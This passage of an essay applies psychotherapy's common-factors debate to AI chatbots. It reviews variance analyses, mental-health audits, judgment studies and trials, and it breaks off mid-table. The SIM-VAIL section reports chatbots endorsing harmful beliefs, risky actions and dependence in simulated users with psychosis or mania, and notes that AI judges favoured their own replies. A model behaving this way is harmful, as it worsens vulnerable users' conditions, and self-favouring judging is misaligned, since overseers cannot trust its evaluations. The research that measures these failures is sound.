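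Techniques therefore matter in this model too, because they give the therapist a credible plan to offer and the patient something to do, not because each one repairs the fault that its theory blames for the disorder. Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't follow that a therapist can do without a method and simply be nice.

The argument also depends on a clearer distinction between common and specific factors than actually exists. One widely used list of common factors includes reassurance and trust, but also advice, practice and encouragement to face fears. Encouraging people to face their fears is the core of exposure therapy, which most researchers would call a specific technique. *Change in Psychotherapy* (2005) describes the contrast between technique and relationship as a false dichotomy.

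### Are outcomes equal?

Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, collected 23 results from meta-analyses published since 2010, each covering at least ten comparisons between therapies. The table shows seven. Differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number favours the therapy named first.

| Disorder | Therapies compared | Difference | 95% interval |
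|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | CBT and other therapies | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Depression | CBT and supportive therapy | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| Depression | Non-directive supportive therapy and other therapies | −0.20 | −0.32 to −0.08 |
| Eating disorders | CBT and other therapies | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Trauma-focused CBT and other therapies | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
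| Post-traumatic stress | CBT and EMDR, which uses guided eye movements | −0.43 | −0.86 to −0.01 |
| Psychotic disorders | Befriending and other therapies | −0.37 | −0.60 to −0.13 |

Ten of the 23 differences were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one. Some of the meta-analyses share trials, so these aren't ten independent findings. Five of the differences were 0.25 or smaller, and the other five were between 0.31 and 0.54.

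Whether reviewers find a difference also depends on which therapies they compare. In *Is cognitive-behavioral therapy more effective than other therapies?*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies with 1,981 patients, CBT did better than psychodynamic therapy but not better than interpersonal or supportive therapy. The choice of measure matters too. The National Elf Service's *Everyone's a winner, all must have prizes* summarises a meta-analysis of depression trials in which patients' and clinicians' ratings gave different results. The researchers who did the meta-analysis called the Dodo bird verdict "the right answer for the wrong question".

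DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005) write in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument* that asking which therapy is best overall is like asking whether insulin is better than an antibiotic without naming the disease. They list four disorders for which one therapy has repeatedly beaten a plausible alternative: obsessive compulsive disorder, panic disorder, post-traumatic stress and social phobia. For panic disorder, cognitive therapy did better than applied relaxation in three studies. This is the most convincing case because applied relaxation was a serious treatment for panic and its developer ran one of the studies. The obsessive compulsive disorder trials are weaker evidence because they compared exposure with ordinary relaxation training, which few people would expect to cure compulsions.

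Supporters of the common-factors view have two replies to findings like these. The first is that the therapy that did worse was often not meant to work. For example, a 1998 meta-analysis found that CBT for depression did better than other therapies, but Wampold and others later found that it did no better than the therapies that were meant to work. This reply is fair, but it doesn't explain the result for EMDR and CBT, which were both meant to work.

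The other reply concerns researchers' allegiance, their belief that a particular therapy is superior. Researchers who favour a therapy may train and supervise its therapists better, or run a trial with weaknesses that benefit it. In a review of 29 meta-analyses that Cuijpers and colleagues cite, allegiance correlated with outcome at 0.26, equivalent to a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. This is more than twice the upper limit for the average difference between therapies in the 1997 study. The correlation may not be entirely due to bias, since researchers may also come to favour a therapy because it has worked.

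Both replies are too easy to make, because someone can nearly always find a reason why the losing therapy was at a disadvantage. Wampold and colleagues describe a trial of marital therapy in which 3% of couples had divorced four years after an insight-oriented therapy, compared with 38% after a behavioural one. The psychologist Neil Jacobson objected that the insight therapists had relied on general clinical sensitivity, which their manual allowed and the behavioural manual didn't mention. Jacobson may have been right, but if every win for a therapy is attributed to bias or unrecognised common factors, no trial could ever count against the Dodo bird verdict. Reviewers could test the replies by rating every trial for allegiance and for whether both therapies were meant to work. According to Cuijpers and colleagues, nobody has done this systematically for all the meta-analyses.

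Small trials cause the opposite problem, because they hide real differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, a trial with two equal groups needs about

$$N = \frac{31.4}{d^2}$$

patients in total. Cuijpers and colleagues put the smallest difference that matters to depressed patients at roughly 0.24, which requires about 548 patients. In 46 trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy, the average was 52. A trial of that size would miss a real difference of 0.24 about six times out of seven, so a single "no significant difference" tells us very little.

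Meta-analysis can make up for small trials, and for depression it largely has. The interval for CBT compared with all other therapies, −0.10 to 0.08, excludes an average difference of 0.24 in either direction. But meta-analysis can't correct for poor trial quality. Only 22% of 289 controlled trials of therapy for depression had a low risk of bias, and those trials alone are too few to detect small differences.

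More recent work hasn't changed the picture much. *Determining What is Common* (2025) still describes equal outcomes as mostly supported by research, and its evidence includes a 2014 meta-analysis by Marcus and colleagues. *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?*, from the statistics blog Replication Index, reanalysed trials that compared therapy with a waiting list or with usual care. It found generally modest differences between types of therapy, but the measured benefit of therapy was 0.23 standard deviations larger against a waiting list than against usual care. The analysis left out trials with negative results and very imprecise trials, which would itself make therapies look more alike. Overall, the first premise holds quite well for depression but is doubtful for post-traumatic stress and panic, and it is untested for most of the roughly 75,000 combinations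 of 250 therapies and 300 disorders.

### Would specific factors make outcomes differ?

The second premise is weaker than the first, because two treatments can work equally well for different reasons. DeRubeis and colleagues give the example of antidepressants. Older drugs that act mainly on norepinephrine and newer ones that act on serotonin are about equally effective, but hardly anyone concludes that both work through something non-specific. For some disorders, such as panic disorder, a drug and a psychotherapy are both effective. If equal outcomes implied a shared mechanism, the drug and the psychotherapy would have to work in the same way.

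Cuijpers and colleagues explain how different therapies could treat depression equally well in different ways. Depression affects thoughts, behaviour and relationships together. CBT might start with a patient's thoughts, and the patient might then go out more and quarrel less. Interpersonal therapy might start with the quarrels, and the patient's gloomy thoughts might lift as a result.

Different techniques could also reach the same result through a shared mechanism. Behavioural activation gets depressed people to do more and doesn't target their thoughts directly, yet *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* raises the possibility that both it and CBT work by changing negative thinking. Cuijpers and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 26 studies in which CBT reduced dysfunctional thinking, but on most measures other therapies and antidepressants reduced it just as much. Changed thinking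 may be what cures depression, however it comes about, or negative thinking may be just another symptom that fades as people recover.

Equal averages can also hide large differences between patients. Wampold and colleagues mention a trial with depressed people caring for a relative. CBT worked better for long-term carers, and psychodynamic therapy worked better for those who had started more recently. An average over both groups could show no difference between the therapies, even though the choice mattered for nearly every patient. Researchers have known about this problem since at least 1967, when Gordon Paul proposed asking which treatment, by whom, works best for which person with which problem. Trials can't cover all the combinations because there are far too many.

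### Adding and removing components

Component studies test more directly whether a specific technique has an effect. Researchers compare a therapy with a version that has one component removed or added. If outcomes differ, the component probably contributed. If common factors explain the benefits of therapy, removing one technique should make no difference, as long as what remains is still a credible therapy.

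*Where Are the Specific Ingredients?* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) pooled 27 studies that compared therapies with and without a particular component, and found no significant difference. Cuijpers and colleagues describe two later meta-analyses with more mixed results. In the first, which covered 66 studies, removing a component made no significant difference, but adding one brought a small benefit. This benefit seemed to grow after therapy ended, though a reanalysis did not confirm the growth. The second, which covered 16 studies of depression, found that full treatments did better than reduced ones by 0.21 standard deviations.

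Detecting a difference of 0.21 takes about 710 patients, by the formula above. In the depression meta-analysis, 16 of the 22 comparisons had less than a tenth of the patients they needed. The only study large enough found that adding training in handling emotions to CBT helped. Three studies also found that therapy focused on patients' thoughts worked better when behavioural activation was added. But only one of the 16 studies in the meta-analysis had a low risk of bias, so this evidence for specific factors is only suggestive.

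Averaging over different components is questionable in any case. If one technique is essential and nine are filler, the average effect of removing a technique will be close to zero. Removing a technique may also make no difference because another does the same job, even if the therapy wouldn't work without at least one of them.

### The evidence for the relationship

Evidence that specific factors are weak would not by itself show that common factors are strong. The main direct evidence for common factors is about the alliance, meaning the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on therapy's goals and tasks. In a meta-analysis of about 200 studies that Cuijpers and colleagues cite, patients with a stronger alliance had better outcomes, and the alliance accounted for 7.5% of the variance in outcomes.

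The link between alliance and recovery is only a correlation, and DeRubeis and colleagues offer several explanations for it. A good therapist may create a strong alliance that helps the patient recover. But some patients may get on well with almost any therapist and would have recovered anyway, and others may like their therapist more because they already feel better. Newer studies that repeatedly measured the alliance suggest that it can improve before symptoms do, which counts against the last explanation, though something else could still be improving both.

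Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both, although they think both are likely to play a part. To establish that a factor causes recovery, researchers would have to show that it changes before the symptoms do, that more of it brings more improvement, and that nothing else explains the link. They would also need experiments that change the factor deliberately and a good theory of why it works. No common or specific factor has met all these requirements. *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* (Herbener and Damholdt, 2025) also finds the evidence inconclusive.

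Many clinicians nevertheless cite exact percentages. A pie chart published in 1992 attributes 30% of patients' improvement to common factors and 15% to specific ones, but these figures were rough impressions from the literature. A later meta-analysis estimated the shares for depression. It attributed 33% of improvement to outside causes (the improvement seen without therapy), 50% to common factors (the extra improvement from supportive counselling) and 17% to specific factors (any further gain from other therapies). The last figure depended heavily on researchers' allegiance. The method also assumes that the three amounts simply add up, the assumption Lewontin objected to.

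### Do therapists matter more than techniques?

A second argument for common factors is that outcomes vary more between therapists than between treatments. Wampold and colleagues ended their 1997 article by asking why researchers kept looking for differences between treatments when differences between therapists were larger. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, cite the often-used figures of 8% of the variance in outcomes for the therapist and 0% for the treatment. These come from Kim and colleagues' disputed analysis, but larger studies support the same pattern, with about 5% for therapists and at most about 1% for the choice between two therapies.

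The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the 1% is for a choice between treatments that researchers already considered good. The 1997 article also lists average differences between therapy, placebo treatment and no treatment. Converting these to variance shares gives very different answers about how much treatment matters:

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Treatment's share of variance |
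|---|---|---|
| One established therapy and another | at most 0.21 | at most 1% |
| Therapy and placebo | 0.48 | 5% |
| Therapy and no treatment | 0.82 | 14% |

The therapist's 5% is larger than the first share, about equal to the second and much smaller than the third. Therapists therefore matter more than treatments when a patient is choosing between established therapies, but not when the patient is deciding whether to have therapy at all.

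A large therapist effect also doesn't show that common factors are responsible for it. Suppose three therapists all treat a fear of contamination with exposure. The first gets patients to touch a door handle and stay with the fear until it fades, the second lets them stop early, and the third explains the exercise so badly that they never try it. Only the first therapist's patients recover. In an analysis of variance, the whole difference would count as a therapist effect because every patient received the same treatment, even though it came from how well the therapists applied a specific technique.

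Kadur and colleagues cite two findings that point the other way. First, how closely therapists follow the treatment manual explains about 0% of the variance in outcomes. But therapists can follow a manual clumsily, so this doesn't rule out differences in skill. Second, in one study, therapists who formed stronger alliances on average also got better results, while differences in alliance between patients of the same therapist did not predict who improved. This fits the idea that good therapists succeed through the relationship. But better results could also cause the stronger alliances, if therapists who are skilled at a technique bring relief early and their patients warm to them because of it.

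### Equal averages in AI research

Researchers comparing AI models could easily make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of a study's users are lonely and benefit from warmth, while the other half need someone to talk them out of a bad plan. A warm, agreeable model improves the lonely users' outcomes by 10 points and does nothing for the others. A blunter model helps only the second group, also by 10 points. Both models improve outcomes by 5 points on average, so comparing the averages wouldn't show that a model's character determines which users benefit. Matching each user to the right model would double the average improvement.

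Equal outcomes across methods wouldn't show that method is irrelevant. A model that follows CBT and a model that mainly listens might help in different ways or help different people. The instructions may also have barely changed what the model did. Psychotherapy researchers have often been unable to check this. In one well-known comparison of two therapies, they coded less than 3% of what was said. With AI, every word is on record, so researchers can check whether two methods differed in content before interpreting equal outcomes.

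Some experiments that are hard to do with therapists should be easier with models. Cuijpers and colleagues describe a possible trial in which some therapists deliberately strengthen the alliance while others keep it steady, but this raises ethical problems and depends on therapists controlling their own warmth. With a model, a researcher can change the instructions about warmth and leave those about technique alone. Component studies are easier too, because deleting an instruction from a prompt takes seconds and 710 users is not a large number for a chatbot. The model may still carry out the deleted step because of its training, so the transcripts need checking here too.

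Researcher allegiance is likely to be at least as much of a problem in studies of AI models as it is in psychotherapy research. Companies test their own models against competitors' models. A researcher who has spent months on a detailed CBT prompt may compare it with a one-line instruction to be supportive, which is like comparing a therapy with one that was never meant to work.

Common factors may also work differently when no human is involved. Herbener and Damholdt argue that users who know they are talking to a machine may not take its warmth as a sign that anyone values them, and may have less faith in it than in a qualified professional. This is a theory, and people vary in how much of a mind they see in a chatbot. If the theory is right, making a model warmer could help less than research on human therapists suggests, and a sound method might matter more.

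## Tests in which many models face the same cases

Crossed designs, in which every model or therapist handles the same cases, are much easier to run with AI models, because two therapists can't both start from scratch with the same patient. Several teams published large crossed studies of models in 2026. These studies mostly scored what the models wrote, so their results show how differently models behave but not whether anyone was better off.

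### Nine chatbots and thirty simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with SIM-VAIL, an automated audit in which one AI model plays a vulnerable user and another scores the chatbot's replies. The 30 user profiles paired each of five vulnerabilities with each of six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The intents were what the user wanted from the chatbot: agreement with a harmful belief, permission for a risky action, reassurance that would help them avoid something, a relationship to depend on, help in playing down symptoms, or admiration for their distress. For example, one simulated user with depression describes suffering as a sign of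 depth and invites the chatbot to agree.

Each profile had three conversations of up to ten exchanges with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the chatbot's behaviour in each conversation from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with OCD. They were also worse when users wanted admiration for their distress, a relationship to depend on or help with a risky action than when users mainly wanted reassurance. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst.

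Weilnhammer and colleagues tested whether these differences were statistically significant but didn't report variance shares. The shares below are a calculation made here from their F statistics. An F statistic compares the variation from one source with the chance variation between repeats of the same conversation, each averaged over its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent comparisons). Multiplying F by its degrees of freedom gives the total variation from that source, in units in which the repeats contribute 540. Every combination of profile and chatbot occurred equally often, so the totals add up, and each source's share is

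$$\text{share}_j = \frac{df_j \times F_j}{\sum_i df_i \times F_i + 540}$$

| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | F | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 4 | 105.72 | 422.9 | 15% |
| Intent | 5 | 26.68 | 133.4 | 5% |
| Vulnerability × intent | 20 | 17.42 | 348.4 | 13% |
| Chatbot | 8 | 102.40 | 819.2 | 30% |
| Vulnerability × chatbot | 32 | 4.65 | 148.8 | 5% |
| Intent × chatbot | 40 | 2.31 | 92.4 | 3% |
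| Vulnerability × intent × chatbot | 160 | 1.60 | 256.0 | 9% |
| Repeats of the same conversation | 540 | 1 | 540.0 | 20% |

The user's profile (vulnerability, intent and the combination of the two) accounts for 33% of the variation, and the chatbot for 30%. The three statistical interactions involving the chatbot add up to 18%, but chance inflates that figure. Chance alone gives every source an F of about 1, so a source with 160 degrees of freedom looks large even if it has no effect. Subtracting the contribution expected from chance lowers the interactions to 10%, but the profile and the chatbot only to about 32% and 29%. In this test, some chatbots were riskier than others with most users, and some users drew riskier replies from most chatbots.

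Intent, the closest thing in SIM-VAIL to the request, accounts for only 5% on its own. The effect of a request depended heavily on who made it, so the combination of vulnerability and intent accounts for another 13%. For instance, users with OCD mostly got safe replies unless they wanted a relationship to depend on or help with a risky action. The researchers chose all six intents because they can make mental illness worse. If some users had asked for a sleep routine or help with a letter to their landlord, the request would probably have accounted for more. Simulated users with no mental health problem got significantly safer replies with the same six intents, so the intents weren't enough to cause the problem by themselves. The study didn't test the effect of method, because nobody told the chatbots to use one.

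All nine chatbots behaved much alike with users who had OCD, but with mania the two Grok models became far riskier than the rest. Therapists' results also differ more when patients are worse off. Part of the difference between conditions may come from the scale, though, because safe replies all score close to 1, which leaves little room for chatbots to differ. Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis, so a test of single replies would have missed much of the risk.

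### Newer versions and rewritten messages

The nine models came out between May 2024 and September 2025. Newer versions generally behaved more safely than older ones from the same developer, but Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3. The comparison covers only four pairs, and one seems to be Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which differ in size, not generation.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran two experiments to find out what caused the bad replies. In roughly 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored 7 or more. They replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one and had the same chatbot answer again. The new replies were clearly less concerning than fresh replies to the original messages. In the other experiment, they kept the user's message, replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five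 exchanges scored 0.41 points lower on average, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading.

The same model therefore behaves differently depending on how the user phrases things and what the model has already written. After a few exchanges, the user and the model are each reacting to the other, so neither may be solely to blame for a bad conversation. The second experiment also suggests that a single correction helps only a little, since 0.41 points is small on a ten-point scale.

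### What simulated users and AI judges leave out

Claude played the simulated users, with instructions to steer each conversation towards a reply that a clinician would object to. The scores therefore measure how chatbots behave under pressure, and are weak evidence of how often ordinary users get bad advice. Real people may also react quite differently from simulated ones. The chatbots ran without the consumer apps' system prompts, memory and safety filters, any of which could change the ranking.

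Twenty-seven doctors checked a sample of the exchanges. They rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as plausible or genuine, but they often disagreed about the chatbots' replies. Two doctors' ratings of the same replies correlated at only 0.41, while a doctor's ratings correlated with the AI judge's at 0.49. The AI judge therefore agreed with doctors at least as well as they agreed with each other, although that is a low standard.

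Another worry is that a Claude model may have come first because Claude models played the users and did the scoring. The researchers found that AI judges were lenient towards their own replies, by 0.9 points on average, although no model judged itself in the main results. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9 instead of 1.02. This is still better than the runner-up's 3.02, but the runner-up wasn't retested with GPT-5, so the two scores aren't quite comparable.

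### Did the simulated person feel better?

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, came closer to measuring an outcome. They created seven simulated people with different personalities, each of whom had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each simulated person talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2, for a total of 28 conversations. GPT-5.4 then compared the person's first two messages with their last two to estimate how their stress, positive emotions and negative emotions had changed.

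The four models didn't differ significantly on any of the three measures (p = 0.11, 0.44 and 0.14). Differences between the seven simulated people accounted for 45–56% of the variance in emotional change. A study of this size could only have detected a very large difference between models, so these results don't show that the model hardly matters in a crisis. On a scale from 1 to 5, negative emotions fell by 1.01 points with GPT-4.1 and by 0.23 points with Claude, yet the differences among the four models weren't significant.

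Judging from the published figures, the models accounted for about 13% of the variance in the change in stress, 6% for positive emotions and 14% for negative ones. Chance alone would produce 6–8%. These results are compatible with no model effect, but also with one larger than the 5% typical of human therapists. Fonseca and colleagues call their statistical tests exploratory.

The models did behave clearly differently in the same conversations. On a 36-point scale of skill in crisis support, Claude averaged 31.1, DeepSeek 28.3, GPT-4.1 22.9 and Mistral 19.6. The model accounted for about 75% of the variance in skill, by the same kind of calculation. Mistral offered solutions too early about four times per conversation, while each of the others did so about once.

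The simulated people's stress and negative emotions fell least with Claude, which scored highest for skill, and most with GPT-4.1, which came third. With only seven simulated people, this could easily be chance. It might also be an artefact, if a simulated person's mood just reflects the language of the model it is talking to. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the model whose replies are rated most skilful also has the best outcomes.

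All four models wrote between 1.8 and 3.3 words for every word from the person in distress, and they tended to propose solutions before exploring the situation. Shared faults like these don't add to the differences between models, so a model effect of zero could mean that all the models are good or that they all make the same mistake.

### Predicting what real people wanted

For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven Americans had 200 real conversations with anonymous models on topics such as money, friends and romantic relationships. After each conversation, the participants reviewed it and recorded how they had felt at each point and what they had wanted from the model. They also compared three versions of each reply: the original, one the model had revised to suit them and one they had written themselves. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then read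 the conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers. The test measures how well models understand what a person wants, which is only one part of helping them.

On a combined score out of 100, the models ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3. Every model did 8–14 points worse on the harder half of the conversations than on the easier half, but the order of the models stayed much the same, so there was little sign of an interaction between model and difficulty. The gap between the halves was more or less guaranteed, because Lubrano and colleagues defined the harder half as the conversations on which the models had done worst on average.

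The models' ranking depended heavily on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, with 65% correct compared with 50% for guessing. It was worst at predicting which behaviours the participant had wanted, such as offering advice, while Mistral Large was best. The model accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in how accurately emotions were identified, but 20% of the variance in how accurately preferences were predicted. The topic of conversation never accounted for more than 2.2%, but people discussing the same topic can want different kinds of help, such as sympathy about money or help with a budget.

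All eleven models were worse at tracking the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis. The average tracking score was 0.20 for these participants and 0.31 for the others. With only eleven participants, a few unusual people could account for the difference. If the difference holds more widely, switching to another model wouldn't solve the problem.

### The same case from a clinician, a relative and a patient

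In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same 19 mental health cases, each worded as if it came from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Each prompt ended with one of five questions. One was an open question about what the model would recommend, and the others were about medication, therapy, medical procedures or apps. With three repeats, the models gave 35,055 answers. They included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, which are newer than any models in the other studies here.

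The models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of their answers to patients and relatives and in 66% of their answers to clinicians. All 41 models showed this difference. The model mattered more when clinicians were asking. Claude Opus 4.5 gave this advice in 18% of answers to clinicians and Grok 4.3 in 95%, but with patients the figures were 86% and 98%. Whether an answer included a disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" depended mostly on the model. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

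What a patient asked could determine whether they heard about a treatment. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medication, the models recommended it in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of answers to patients. When asked an open question, they recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. The models could provide information about the drug, but most patients would have had to ask about medication to learn of it.

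The models also made some suggestions much more often when asked a narrow question. For OCD, they recommended deep brain stimulation, which involves implanting electrodes, in 95% of answers about procedures and 13% of answers to the open question. They rated it −1.8 as a first choice on a scale from −3 to +3. Nearly all the answers suggested it only for patients whom other treatments had failed, so it wasn't necessarily bad advice.

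Flathers and colleagues didn't define correct answers, so we can't tell from their study whether patients or clinicians got better advice. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder. The relative's version named it in only six and the patient's in only seven, so some of the difference between clinicians and patients may come from the diagnosis rather than from who was asking. The study also didn't calculate variance shares, but its results for lisdexamfetamine show that a request can change the content of advice from almost every model, even though intent's share in SIM-VAIL was only 5%.

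### When the help is a judgment

Some users want an assessment, as Chris did when asking whether an absent partner had a personality disorder. Two teams have measured how much different sources contribute to the variance in such judgments.

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 openly available models rate depression from transcripts of 189 interviews. Lin combined each model with different instructions and answer formats to make 880 "raters", and compared their scores with a questionnaire the interviewees had filled in. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, nearly three times as much as stable differences between interviewees (10.5%). Another 15.8% came from the interaction between model and answer format, and 8.1% from models scoring particular people differently.

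Much of this came from how readily each model flagged people as depressed. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were about equally good at ranking people from less to more depressed. But out of 100 people like those in the study, Qwen would flag 24 as probably depressed and Mistral would flag 80. About 30 of the 100 would count as depressed on the questionnaire, and Qwen would miss 14 of them while Mistral would miss one. Trivial changes to the instructions had similar effects. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

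Differences in strictness are fairly easy to correct. When Lin used 40 people with known questionnaire results to reset each rater's cut-off, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Other disagreement between raters is harder to fix. Differences between raters that were the same for every interviewee made up 69% of the variance. Only a third of the remaining variance came from stable differences between interviewees, and most of the other two-thirds came from disagreement about how the interviewees compared with one another.

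In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate seven aspects of teaching in transcripts of American primary-school maths lessons, using three types of prompt. They compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, relative to what the pupils' earlier results predicted. They then divided up the variance in the squared error (the square of the gap between a model's rating and the pupils' progress).

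The model accounted for 7% of this variance and the prompt for 2%. Hardy and Kim estimate that the choice of model, prompt or both reliably accounts for only 15% of the error. They conclude that switching models or rewording prompts won't reliably fix the errors, and that most of the problem is common to all the models. The second conclusion is less sound than the first, because two of the largest items in their results, at 19% and 14%, are interactions in which particular models did badly on particular lessons. The choice of model therefore affected the error on a given lesson, though no model was much better than the others across all lessons.

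The 2% for prompts is too uncertain to show that prompts don't matter. Its interval runs from 0 to 58%, probably because there were only three types of prompt. All three asked for the same rating, and they differed in whether they explained the scale or asked the model to reason step by step. These differences are much smaller than those between two methods of helping someone.

### Why the shares differ so much

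The model's share of the variance ranges from almost nothing to three-quarters:

| Study | What the researchers scored | Model's share | Share of the person or case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Concerning behaviour | 30% | 33% |
| Fonseca and colleagues | Skill in crisis support | 75% | 10% |
| Fonseca and colleagues | Change in a simulated person's emotions | 6–14% | 45–56% |
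| Lubrano and colleagues | Identifying emotions | 0.3% | not reported |
| Lubrano and colleagues | Predicting preferences | 20% | not reported |
| Lin | Depression score | 30% | 10.5% |
| Hardy and Kim | Squared error in judging lessons | 7% | 2% |

The biggest reason the shares differ is that the researchers scored different things. A score for behaviour rates the model's own replies, so it directly reflects differences between models. How a person feels afterwards also depends on their personality and situation. The two rows from Fonseca and colleagues come from the same 28 conversations, but the model's share is 75% for scores of the replies and 14% or less for scores about the person. The 30% in SIM-VAIL is a share of behaviour, while the 5% for human therapists is a share of patients' outcomes, so the two figures don't show that AI models matter six times as much as therapists.

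The results also depend on which cases and models are tested, since a wider range of either accounts for a larger share of the variation. Weilnhammer and colleagues included one chatbot that was safe with almost everyone and others that were risky with most users. Lin included some very small models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, and the larger models were better at ranking people. A clinic choosing between three leading models would probably see smaller differences than either study found.

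Researchers also disagree about what counts as error. Lin analysed raw scores, while Hardy and Kim analysed squared error. If a lesson deserves a 5, and one model gives it a 7 and another a 3, their raw scores differ by 4 points, but both have a squared error of 4. An analysis of squared error can therefore find almost no model effect even when the models give opposite advice.

The shares of variance for SIM-VAIL and the depression ratings come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and there are none for the audit with the newest models. The model's share could shrink if developers' safety training converges. If every chatbot scored as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in SIM-VAIL, there would be almost no variance left to divide. The model's share could also grow if more developers released a successor like Grok 4 while others improved.

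### Errors that models share

The best evidence for shared errors in Hardy and Kim's study comes from comparing the models with each other. Their ratings of the same lesson were closer to one another than to those of trained human observers. When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which three models agreed, the match with pupils' progress often got worse. The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same lesson, even when the size of their errors differed. Pupils' progress is a noisy measure, and even the experts' ratings matched it only weakly, but noise alone wouldn't explain why the match got worse when the models agreed.

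Hardy and Kim blame the internet text that all the models were trained on, because it contains hardly any real classroom talk. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Developers also use similar post-training methods, which could train different models toward the same notion of what good teaching sounds like.

Lin's figures give a rough estimate of how many mistakes models share. To remove differences in strictness, Lin had each reasonably accurate rater flag the same number of people. A typical rater then disagreed with the questionnaire about 24% of people, and two raters disagreed with each other about 18%. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so each was wrong alone about 9% of people, which leaves 15% of people about whom both were wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about only 6 or 7%. The two raters therefore shared more than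 half of their mistakes. Some pairs used the same model with different settings, which raises the shared portion a little, and the questionnaire itself will sometimes have been wrong.

A second opinion from another model is therefore worth less to a user than it seems. If Chris had asked two models about the absent partner and both had suggested a personality disorder, they might both have been making the same mistake. In Lin's study, a majority vote among many raters was only slightly more accurate (78%) than a single corrected rater (75%).

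Shared errors are also a problem for tests that rely on AI judges. In SIM-VAIL, a second judge from another company gave scores that correlated at 0.91 with the first judge's. This shows that the result didn't depend on one company's judge, but two judges that made the same errors would agree just as closely. The correlation of 0.49 with doctors is more informative, though it covers single replies, not whole conversations.

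## Trials that assign people to different models

Trials that randomly assign people to models can show whether the people do any better, without their own choice of model distorting the comparison. In a large trial of medical decisions, clear differences between three models disappeared once people used them. In a larger trial of political persuasion, differences between models remained, and persuasiveness differed more between two versions of the same model than between a good strategy and a plain instruction.

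### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having certain symptoms at home, choose what to do, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

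The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants with a model didn't know which one they had. Most people worked through two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

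When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. With people involved, about 43% of answers were right overall, and no model's users differed significantly from the control group. With 600 answers per group, the largest of the three published chi-squared values, 0.34, corresponds to a gap of 1.7 percentage points from the control group. The users of any two models were therefore at most about 3 points apart, although the models alone were up to 16 points apart. GPT-4o's users did more than 20 points worse than GPT-4o alone, while Llama 3's users did about 5 points worse than Llama 3 alone.

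The trial was too small to rule out modest differences. The margin of error for the gap between two groups is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.43 \times 0.57}{600}} = 0.056$$

or 5.6 points. The original 16-point gap therefore can't have survived, but a gap of 5 points could have.

People given a model named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of answers, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The scenario mattered far more than the model. In several pairings of model and scenario, fewer than 20% of users' answers were right, even though the model had scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions.

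### Where the differences between models disappeared

Bean and colleagues also searched every conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned, so readers can trace medical knowledge from the model to the user's final answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
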